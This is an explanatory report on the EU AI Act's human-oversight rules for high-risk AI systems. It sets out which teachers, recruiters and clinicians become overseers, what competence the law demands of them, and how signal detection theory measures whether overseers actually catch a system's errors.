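# Teachers, HR staff and clinicians as the legal overseers of high-risk AI systems

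## What does EU law require of the person who oversees a high-risk AI system?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, requires transparency about some others and leaves most software alone. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which companies may sell and organisations may use only under certain conditions. One condition is human oversight. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign someone to monitor it, and that person must be able to reject its output. In a school, a personnel department or a hospital, this person will usually be a teacher, a recruiter or a clinician with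 no technical training.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the wording of the oversight duty unchanged.

### Provider, deployer and overseer

The Act divides most of the responsibility between two parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in its work. When a software company sells an essay-marking tool to a secondary school, the company is the provider and the school is the deployer. The teacher who works with the tool is neither. The Act has no single word for the people who oversee a system. It calls them "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", which this report shortens to "overseers". A self-employed doctor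 who buys a diagnostic system is a deployer, because the definition covers individuals as well as organisations, and she will probably have to be her own overseer.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. A school that uses a general-purpose chatbot to grade final exams could become a provider this way. It would then have to produce the design features and written instructions that a supplier would otherwise have delivered. The chatbot's maker does not have to help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

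### The two routes into the high-risk class

The first route to high-risk status is Annex III of the Act, a list of uses. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the areas it covers, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, includes exam scoring and CV-sorting software among its examples.

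Annex I lists EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. Medical devices are the main case for hospitals, and the Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Which annex applies depends on what the system is for, so one hospital can have systems under both. Its software for ranking job applicants falls under Annex III, while the AI in its surgical robot falls under Annex I and has a later deadline.

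A provider can keep an Annex III system from being classed as high-risk by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's view in its draft guidelines on classification is that keeping a human in the process does not exempt a system, because human involvement cannot change the purpose for which the provider intends it. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight can hardly be a reason to exempt them.

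### What the provider must make possible

The main rules on oversight are in Article 14, and they bind the provider. Under the amended text, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system, as delivered, must give the overseer.

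The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A recruiter, for example, might need to know that a ranking tool was trained on data from few applicants with foreign degrees, and to notice when it repeatedly ranks such applicants at the bottom.

The overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, including when it is wrong. The Act describes this as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" and stresses systems that supply information or recommendations for a human decision, as most tools in schools, personnel departments and clinics do. The other four requirements concern the overseer's knowledge of the system or her controls over it, and a provider can do a good deal to support these through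 documentation and interface features. It is harder for a provider to make overseers aware of their own habits of mind. The Act also requires only awareness, and a person may know that people over-rely on machines and still do it.

The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, using the interpretation tools available. If a system gives a chest scan a score of 0.8, the clinician needs to know whether that is the probability of disease, the scan's rank among other scans, or the system's confidence in its answer.

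The overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, change or reverse its output. A decision to set an output aside is an override. The wording attaches no condition to this power, such as requiring the overseer to prove an error.

Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely, through a "stop" button or a similar control. The meaning is clear for a surgical robot, but stopping a CV-ranking tool may only mean not running the next batch.

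Article 14 places no duty on overseers to do these five things, but it requires the provider to supply the system so that they "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do them. A teacher who overlooks a wrong mark has therefore not broken Article 14, though a provider whose tool gives her no means of seeing how the mark came about may well have.

Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems "effectively", but the Act sets no numerical standard for this. Under Article 9, providers must test these systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, and the tests must ensure compliance with the group of requirements that includes Article 14. This suggests that providers should test whether people can in fact oversee their products. But neither article specifies what share of wrong outputs an overseer should catch, or requires the test subjects to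 be teachers or nurses.

The law is stricter for AI systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control, and the system's logs must identify those who did the checking. Systems used for exam marks, job applications or medical scans need only one overseer, and Article 12, on record-keeping, does not require their logs to identify that person.

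### From the instructions to a named person

Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy to expect, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures from Article 14, including the technical aids for interpreting outputs, and, where relevant, explain how to collect and read the logs. When deciding how to reduce risks, the provider must consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer and, where appropriate, offer training (Article 9(5)). A company that sells to primary schools, for example, cannot assume that staff are trained in statistics.

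The instructions must be comprehensible "to deployers", meaning the organisation. Article 26 does not expressly require a head teacher to pass them on to the teacher who oversees the system, although a school that failed to do so would struggle to show that it had met its next duty.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 26 defines none of these words. The most natural way to judge what is "necessary" is by the list of abilities in Article 14(4), since the overseer will have to exercise them.

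*Competence* is the ability to do the task. The Act does not require any degree or certificate. A teacher who oversees an essay-marking tool surely needs both skill in judging essays and some understanding of where the tool goes wrong, and even twenty years of teaching provide only the first.

*Training* is a separate requirement from competence, so seniority alone is not enough. It is also stricter than the general duty in Article 4, which requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26(2) has no such limit, so the overseer must have the training that the task calls for.

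An overseer needs *authority* for her overrides to take effect. Suppose a recruiter can use the software to move a rejected candidate back onto the shortlist, but her manager expects her to clear every such change with him first. She has the ability that Article 14(4) describes, but her employer has arguably not given her the authority that Article 26(2) requires.

*Support* is the vaguest of the four. It could mean technical help, a colleague to consult, or backing from management when an override turns out badly. Most obviously, it could mean time, because an overseer with one hour to review two hundred applications cannot make use of the other three.

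Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. Article 26 does not specify how many overseers there should be, how many hours they need or whether they must be assigned in writing. The Digital Omnibus now requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, so the requirements for overseers may become more specific before they apply.

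### The other duties that shape the job

The remaining duties in Article 26 also fall on the organisation, but it relies on its staff's observations, so the overseer is likely to do much of the practical work.

The deployer must follow the system's instructions for use and monitor how it operates. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk as the Act defines it, even when properly used, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act), and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents immediately. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A ranking tool that discriminates unlawfully against older applicants could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone, and the recruiter who reads the rankings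 every day is best placed to notice.

Where the deployer controls the system's input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep any automatic system logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A public authority must check that the system is listed in the EU's database of high-risk systems and may not use a system that isn't.

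Deployers also have duties to the people their systems affect. Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about individuals must inform those individuals, so a job applicant or an exam candidate should learn that AI had a part in the result. Article 26(11) does not cover Annex I products, so it gives a patient no right to be told that an AI-based medical device processed her scan, though she may have that right under other law. Some deployers of Annex III systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

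### An older rule about humans in decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Lawyers often equate this rule with the newer duty of human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the two differ in structure. On the common reading of Article 22, there is no decision without a human's contribution. An overseer under Article 14 supervises a process that would run without her, and her role is to step in and change its course when something is wrong.

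Baum and Laux offer a general taxonomy and do not claim to interpret the Act's terms, but their distinction shows a difficulty for the professions. A recruiter who must sign off every shortlist is a gate, even if her signature is routine. If her employer also names her as overseer, she has to correct a process she is part of, including her own habit of agreeing with the tool. The Act's drafters clearly foresaw such cases, since its warning about automation bias singles out systems that advise human decision-makers. Baum and Laux regard the double role as a problem that system designers have to address. Signing the shortlist may go some way towards satisfying Article 22, depending on how courts read it, but it does not show that she is prepared to intervene, which oversight requires.

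### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules, including Article 26, were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for Annex I products. So as of December 2026, Article 26 does not yet require any school, employer or hospital to designate an overseer.

The delay came mainly because the measures meant to support compliance were not ready. These include harmonised standards, technical documents that providers can follow to be presumed compliant. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published one such standard, on quality management. The standard on human oversight is still in preparation. According to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026*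 (2026), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute, it will cover transparency and human oversight in any sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It is therefore unlikely to tell schools and hospitals that only use such systems whom to appoint as overseers.

The rules for medical devices may also change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and in those areas it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. These include the provider's oversight duties in Article 14, but not Article 26. A hospital could therefore still have to assign a competent overseer to a device even if medical device law, rather than the AI Act, governed how the device was designed for oversight.

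Many systems already in use will be exempt for longer because of the grace period in Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's rules apply to its operators only once its design changes significantly. The grace period covers the type and model of a system, including copies sold later. If a company first sells a CV-ranking product in October 2027, an employer that buys it in 2029 with its design unchanged also benefits. The recitals of the Omnibus explain this mainly by the needs of providers, but the article refers to "operators", a term that includes deployers, so on its plain wording the employer would not have to assign an overseer either. For private organisations, the exemption has no fixed end date. It lasts until the supplier changes the design significantly, which may happen soon if the software is regularly updated.

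Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline applies to older tools used by those state schools and public hospitals that count as public authorities.

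## Who becomes the overseer in a school, a personnel department and a hospital?

The AI Act leaves each deployer to choose its own overseers, and it requires them only for high-risk systems. A head teacher or hospital manager therefore has to find out whether a product is high-risk before asking who should oversee it. The fullest guidance on this is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which includes many worked examples from schools and recruitment. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably rely on them.

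Classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

### Software that marks exams

The high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III include those that evaluate learning outcomes. The Commission applies this entry only to *summative* assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a course, as a final exam does. It excludes *formative* assessment, which gives students feedback while they are still learning, so a program that comments on practice essays is not high-risk.

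In practice the two kinds of assessment overlap. *Education and vocational training*, a European Commission web page of examples, classifies software that marks quizzes as high-risk if the quizzes count towards the final evaluation, even if the software only proposes the grade. The page also describes a learning assistant that reports on each student's progress at the end of a unit. Its main purpose is feedback, but it is high-risk because teachers also use the reports when deciding end-of-year grades. A teacher could therefore become the legal overseer of software she thinks of as a study aid.

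The provider is the company that sells the software. A school is the deployer for tests it sets itself. If an examination board runs the marking of a national exam, the board is the deployer, and its overseers will be examiners rather than classroom teachers. The rule also covers nurseries, universities, adult education centres and private providers, because the European Commission reads "educational and vocational training institutions" broadly.

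A school that marks exams with a general-purpose chatbot may become its provider, depending largely on how the chatbot's maker advertises it. If the maker presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the chatbot itself as high-risk. The maker would then be the provider, and the school only a deployer. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service does not help the maker if its own examples promote them. A school can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk product or by modifying it substantially.

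The obvious overseer in a school is the subject teacher, who would otherwise have marked the scripts. She can see the pupil's answer, the proposed mark and perhaps a breakdown by criterion. She can change the mark before it counts, or ignore the tool and mark by hand. But she usually cannot see how the tool marks other classes. If it takes two points off every pupil who writes in short, plain sentences, she will notice a few odd marks at most. An exams officer who sees the whole year's results might spot the pattern, but he has not read the scripts. The Act does not limit the number of overseers, so a school could appoint both.

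Stopping the tool is also easier for one class than for the whole school. A teacher who distrusts it can go back to marking by hand, but taking it away from thirty colleagues a week before results are due is a decision for the head. If the head wants the overseer to make that decision, he has to give her the authority in advance.

### Software that ranks job applicants

Annex III also covers systems for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission's *Employment*, another page of examples, describes a typical ranking tool that compares CVs with a job description or with data on past hiring. It produces scores, a list such as the "top 5 candidates" or labels such as "high fit" and "low fit". Recruiters may review, override or supplement these results. The Commission still classes the tool as high-risk, because the rankings are a primary input to the decision and could place women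 or candidates with disabilities lower. Adding a person who could only observe the tool would not change that classification.

The provider is again the software company, and the deployer is usually the employer. If the employer hires a recruitment agency that runs the tool, the agency is the deployer and has to appoint the overseer. The employer then receives a shortlist from a system that its own staff may never have seen.

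In a company, the overseer will probably be the recruiter who handles the vacancy, or a personnel manager responsible for several recruiters. In a small firm it may be the owner. The recruiter sees the ranked list, the scores and any CV she opens. She can invite someone from the bottom of the list. She can also ignore the ranking and read every application herself, which is realistic with twenty applications but hardly possible with two thousand.

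The HR overseer's main difficulty is that she may not see the tool's worst mistakes. If it ranks a weak candidate near the top, somebody will notice at the interview, but a strong candidate ranked near the bottom will not hear back. In the Commission's example of background-check software, employers may exclude people whom it flags as "high risk" before a caseworker has opened their files. An overseer who receives only the files that pass such a filter cannot override the rejections, however competent she is. She would need access to the rejected applications and time to read a sample of them.

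Some systems on the Commission's list act even earlier, such as software that decides which social media users see a job advertisement. It is also high-risk because it affects who learns of the vacancy. The people it leaves out never apply, so the personnel department has no record of them, and the person best placed to oversee the system may work in marketing.

The high-risk class also includes systems used to manage people who already have a job. A system that allocates shifts according to workers' punctuality and ratings is high-risk, and its natural overseer is a shift manager. The Commission also describes a ride-hailing platform that sets drivers' pay by algorithm. Human oversight "exists formally", but the algorithm determines pay in practice and appeals rarely change anything. The Commission uses the example to explain why the system is high-risk, but it also describes an overseer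 whom the platform has appointed in name only.

### Software that reads medical scans

Software that reads scans comes under Annex I, so it is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. A program that a hospital buys separately to find tumours on chest scans has its own intended purpose and is directly subject to medical device law, so the European Commission would treat it as a separate product. Whether it needs an outside assessment depends on its risk class under device law, which the AI Act adopts unchanged. If the EU allowed manufacturers to certify such software without any outside assessment, it could stop being high-risk without an amendment to the AI Act.

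When the AI is built into a scanner, it must also qualify as a safety component. It qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure, including a false negative or false positive, would endanger people or property. Suppose a manufacturer describes a feature as a time-saver because it only sorts the radiologist's queue. The feature would probably still count as a safety component if a fault could leave a patient with a brain haemorrhage at the end of the queue. Paul Weiss (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rules, similarly concludes that a label such as "performance optimiser" does not keep a feature out of this category if a realistic failure would create a physical hazard.

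The provider is normally the manufacturer, and the deployer is the hospital or the imaging company that the hospital sends its scans to. A university hospital that develops its own software and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

In a hospital, the overseer is most likely a radiologist, who has better evidence than the teacher or the recruiter. She has the scan, usually with the suspicious area marked or scored, and she may have earlier images and the patient's history. She can form her own view without the software, write a report that contradicts it, and ignore it for the rest of the day. But to remove it from the hospital's network, she will need help from the IT department and probably a manager's consent.

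However, the person who acts on the software's result may not be the overseer the hospital has named. If an emergency doctor uses the result to treat a patient at three in the morning, a radiologist who reviews the scan at eight cannot intervene in time. The hospital would have to name the night doctors as overseers too, or withhold the software's results from them until a radiologist has reviewed the scan.

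### What medical device law may replace

Article 2(13) of the AI Act gives the Commission a new power to let product law take over some of the provider's duties, while Article 26 stays in place. For medical devices, this could affect both the design for oversight and the instructions that the hospital receives. The overseer need not be worse off, because the text adopted by the European Union lets the Commission limit a requirement only where device law offers equivalent protection and the Act's overall level of protection does not fall. But equivalence is a judgement about health, safety or rights in general, so device law could meet that standard without giving the overseer the same five abilities that Article 14 lists.

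The EU went much further for machinery. The Omnibus moved the machinery regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and Article 26 is not one of them. A factory whose press contains a high-risk AI safety component will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign an overseer to it, although the Commission must write matching safety requirements into machinery law. The EU left medical devices in Section A, so hospitals keep the duty.

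### The doctor who appoints herself

A self-employed doctor who buys software to read ultrasound images is its deployer, and if she works alone, she is also the only person who could be its overseer.

This arrangement gives her the authority she needs, since no manager can stop her from overriding the software, but the other requirements are harder to meet. She has no employer to train her and no colleague to ask about a strange result, so she must arrange training and support herself, most likely with the manufacturer. If she suspects that the device is unsafe, she has to suspend it, report it and deal with the consequences of working without it. Nobody in her practice will notice if she stops looking closely, as someone else might in a hospital.

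A clinician can avoid the role by not running the software. If she refers patients to an imaging centre that uses it, the centre is the deployer and she only reads its reports.

### Tools that need no overseer

Article 6(3) allows a provider to exempt an Annex III system from the high-risk class. The high-risk duties of the provider and deployer then don't apply, so a school or employer does not have to appoint an overseer. The exemption does not cover Annex I products, so a manufacturer of scan-reading software cannot use it, however minor the software's task.

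The provider must show that its system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission's examples include a program that averages a student's existing grades, and a program that checks with a bar association whether a job applicant is a registered lawyer.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished. A tool may check a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording, provided that it leaves the substance and difficulty alone.
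- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. One example is a tool that flags when a teacher's marks differ from her usual pattern.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating the documents in an application.

None of these systems materially influences the decision. The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. Sorting applications by the school year a child would enter is procedural, but sorting them into "useful" and "less useful" is a value judgement and does not qualify. Giving an official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, but recommending an outcome in a particular case is not.

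How the teacher is involved matters to a limited extent. If the teacher marks the papers first and the software only looks for inconsistencies afterwards, that order helps the provider show that it meets one of the conditions. It does not help if the software marks first and the teacher checks. The same school could therefore use AI on the same essays with or without an overseer, depending on whether the teacher or the software marks first.

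Under the Act, a system that falls under Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. Software that ranks applicants by suitability does almost exactly that, so it is unlikely to qualify for an exemption. The Commission also assesses connected systems as a whole. A program that copies CVs into a searchable database may be exempt by itself, but if it feeds a program that ranks the candidates, and the two together shape the decision, the combination is high-risk.

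One of the Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with this narrow approach. An invigilator suspects a student of cheating in an online test and uses an AI system to check. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving a completed human activity and exempts the system. Yet the guidelines also require that such an improvement leave people's rights and legal position unchanged, and a report of this kind could start a disciplinary case, which gives the student good reason to want an overseer. The analysis also looks like an automated evaluation of a person's behaviour, which is part of the definition of profiling.

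The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in the EU's database. According to Paul Weiss, the Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty for exempt systems, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form after the EU's data protection bodies objected. Market surveillance authorities can examine the classification, demand corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Until an authority corrects a misclassification, a school that relies on the provider's classification has no overseer in place. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database for exemptions before they buy.

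### How much must the overseer know?

Article 26(2) requires "necessary competence" but doesn't specify a qualification. Article 4, which applies to all AI systems and not only high-risk ones, originally required providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff.

The European Union softened this duty in the Omnibus. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the people who operate AI systems for them. They must consider those people's knowledge, experience and training, the setting in which they use the system, and the people on whom they use it. They need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the recitals, a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies in particular. Some of the work passes to public bodies, as the Commission must publish practical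 examples and the board of national representatives that advises on the Act must recommend common objectives.

Paul Weiss calls the result a "softer, means-based duty" and advises businesses to keep training records and connect their training to the systems they use. The duty covers teachers who mark with AI, recruiters who rank candidates with it and radiologists who read scans with it. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26(2) will also cover those who are overseers. The provisions can fit together in two ways.

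On a strict reading, Article 26(2) is a separate and more demanding rule for a small group of people. The disclaimer in Article 4 begins with "This obligation", which refers only to the duty to support literacy. The EU rewrote Article 4 but left Article 26(2) unchanged in the same legislation. It changed Article 4 because of the burden of bringing all staff up to a given level for all kinds of AI. That reason is much weaker when the rule concerns one or two people and a system that can lead to someone losing a job or missing a diagnosis. On this reading, competence is a result that the deployer has to achieve, so a school with no competent overseer and no means of training one may not use the marking tool.

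On a lenient reading, a deployer complies with Article 26(2) if it picks a sensible candidate, trains her properly and has no reason to doubt that she can do the work. One argument for this reading is that the Act does not define the "necessary" level of knowledge, so an authority can hardly punish a school for falling short of it. Another is that it would be odd for the EU to free employers from guaranteeing anyone's AI literacy and then demand much the same guarantee under the name of competence. A village school with one marking tool also has as little capacity for formal training as the small companies that the recitals mention.

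The readings differ when training fails. Suppose a recruiter attends a good two-day course and still believes that a score of 80 means an 80% chance of doing well in the job. Under the strict reading, her employer is in breach as soon as it makes her the overseer. Under the lenient reading, it is in breach only if it knew of her mistake or should have noticed it.

The strict reading fits the text better. Enforcement may still be closer to the lenient reading, because an inspector can check attendance lists much more easily than whether overseers understand the system. The Commission has yet to issue its guidelines on Article 26, which could narrow the gap by describing what an overseer should be able to do.

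A teacher would need to know which kinds of answer the tool marks badly, such as a correct solution by an unusual method, but neither reading requires her to learn to program. The recruiter would need to know what the score is meant to predict and whose careers the system was trained on. The radiologist would need to know how often the software misses a tumour in patients like hers, rather than in the patients in the manufacturer's trial. She probably has the least to learn, since doctors routinely deal with the error rates of tests. The teacher and the recruiter are used to judging individual essays or candidates, but an overseer must also judge how a tool performs across hundreds of them, which is new to them.

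## What does it take to catch a machine's mistake?

The AI Act sets no numerical standard for effective oversight, but psychologists have a way to measure it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. They analyse this task with signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for problems such as telling aircraft from noise on a radar screen. Here the signal is an error by the system, and Langer and colleagues count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

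### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

An overseer either accepts or overrides each of a system's outputs. Her *hit rate* (*h*) is the share of wrong outputs she overrides, and her *false alarm rate* (*f*) is the share of correct outputs she overrides. Suppose a teacher checks 100 marks assigned by a machine, 10 of which are wrong. If she changes 7 of the wrong marks and 9 of the 90 correct ones, her hit rate is 70% and her false alarm rate is 10%.

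The share of errors an overseer catches means little by itself. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, someone who rejected everything would catch every error. A school that tested its overseers only on the errors they caught would reward suspicion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends that such tests include statements that are surprising but true, and score people on whether they leave these alone.

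How often an overseer catches errors and how often she overrides correct outputs both depend on her sensitivity and her threshold. *Sensitivity* is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The *threshold* is how much evidence of an error she needs before she intervenes. Wrong outputs usually look more suspicious than correct ones, but some errors look plausible and some correct outputs look odd. If she lowers her threshold, she therefore catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs. To catch more errors without overriding more correct outputs, she has to increase her sensitivity.

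The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the teacher above, this is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. Someone who overrides at random has equal *h* and *f*, so their sensitivity is zero.

### When an overseer adds errors

Take a decision with only two possible answers, such as whether to invite an applicant to an interview. Overriding a wrong output then always corrects it, and overriding a correct one always creates an error. Suppose that a missed error and a needless override cost the same, and that the system is wrong at rate *e*. In *N* cases, the overseer corrects *h* × *e* × *N* errors and creates *f* × (1 − *e*) × *N* new ones. She lowers the total only if the first number is larger, which means that

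*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

Put more simply, more than half of her overrides must be right.

An overseer with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% catches 70% of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct outputs. If the system is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors. She corrects 35 of them and misses 15, but she also overrides 95 of the 950 correct outputs, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 110. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases, she corrects 140 of its 200 errors and wrongly overrides 80 of its 800 correct outputs, so the number of errors falls from 200 to 140. Her skill is the same in both cases, but she reduces the number of errors only when the system is wrong more than 12.5% of the time.

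| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases without her | Errors with her | *h*/*f* must exceed | Her *f* must stay below (at *h* = 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 140 | 4 | 17.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 110 | 19 | 3.7% |
| 1% | 10 | 102 | 99 | 0.7% |

A more accurate system leaves the overseer fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to override by mistake. She can respond by intervening less. If the bell-curve model holds, the best she can do with the 5% system at her present sensitivity is to override about 23% of its wrong outputs and 0.6% of its correct ones. This would correct about 12 errors and create about 5, lowering the total from 50 to 44. Such caution keeps her from adding more errors than she corrects, but it leaves most of the system's errors in place. To catch most of them and still lower the total, she would have to be much better at telling wrong outputs from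 correct ones.

People often struggle to tell an AI's mistakes from its correct advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied signal detection theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgements, on tasks from spotting deepfake videos to diagnosing skin cancer. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it contradicted a person's own judgement, people rejected 80% of its wrong advice, but also 66% of its correct advice. Because correct advice was more common, people avoided roughly 10 errors and created roughly 14 in every 100 cases, compared with always accepting the AI's answer. These figures are averages over very different tasks, and only about 150 of the 1,229 participants worked on the medical ones, so they are weak evidence about any one profession.

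According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but still less than its reliability warrants, so they keep overriding it needlessly.

### When errors differ in cost

If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a needless override, the condition becomes *h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/(*k* × *e*). The overseer in the example, whose ratio is 7, then reduces total harm even with the 5% system once *k* exceeds about 2.7. Suppose a missed error does ten units of harm and a needless override does one. Without her, the 50 errors do 500 units of harm. With her, the total falls to 245, with 150 from the 15 missed errors and 95 from the 95 needless overrides.

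The best argument for oversight in medicine is that a missed tumour can kill, while a needless follow-up scan usually does much less harm. But this argument supports overrides only when they risk the less harmful error. A radiologist who orders another scan after the system reports "no tumour" risks a needless test, but if she wrongly dismisses a report of "tumour", she misses the tumour herself. She should therefore need much less evidence to add a warning than to remove one. Similarly, a recruiter who adds someone to the shortlist risks wasting an hour on an interview, while one who removes someone may deprive that person of a job.

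Many decisions also have more than two possible answers, so an override may replace one wrong answer with another. If a teacher changes a mark from 12 to 14 when it should be 16, the new mark is closer but still wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes an experiment on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a hit rate of 39% and a false alarm rate of 23%. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

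### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The overseer's two rates, assumed fixed so far, change in practice as the system improves, because people behave differently when errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which researchers reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, a pattern known as the prevalence effect.

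*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed far more evidence before they reported one, with the threshold rising by 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. Small studies tended to report larger shifts in the threshold, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller.

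People who rarely see errors can still recognise one, but they become slower to act on their suspicion. This hesitation is sensible if a missed error and a needless override do equal harm, since the overseer of an accurate system should rarely intervene. But it is dangerous in cancer screening, where a missed case does much more harm than a needless override.

It is less clear what happens in schools and personnel departments. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they were told hundreds of times that nothing was there and came to expect nothing. Some earlier experiments found the reverse when people sorted items into categories without feedback. As real examples became rarer, people stretched the category to include milder ones. Judging essays or CVs is more like sorting than searching an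 image, and overseers seldom learn whether an override was right. A teacher who works with an accurate marking tool might therefore start changing marks that were fine. The meta-analysis covers only visual searches, so it cannot show whether this happens.

Overseers may also look less carefully. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment it describes, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they were worse at detecting errors than people who did the task by hand.

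Appointing more overseers may not help, since they may all be reluctant to flag a mistake. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a study in which people labelled images, 10% of which were targets. Individuals missed more than half of the targets. Pooling several people's answers raised the miss rate further, because those who overlooked a target outvoted those who saw it.

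Accuracy can also bring more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to develop. Even if better screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

### Knowing something the system does not

Suppose that a diagnostic system is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and a doctor working alone is right in 85%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 185 of every 1,000 cases, and the doctor will be right in about 43 of those and the system in about 142. If she always followed her own judgement rather than the system's, errors would triple from 50 to 150. Her disagreement is therefore only weak evidence that the system is wrong, and she needs some way to tell the 43 cases from the other 142.

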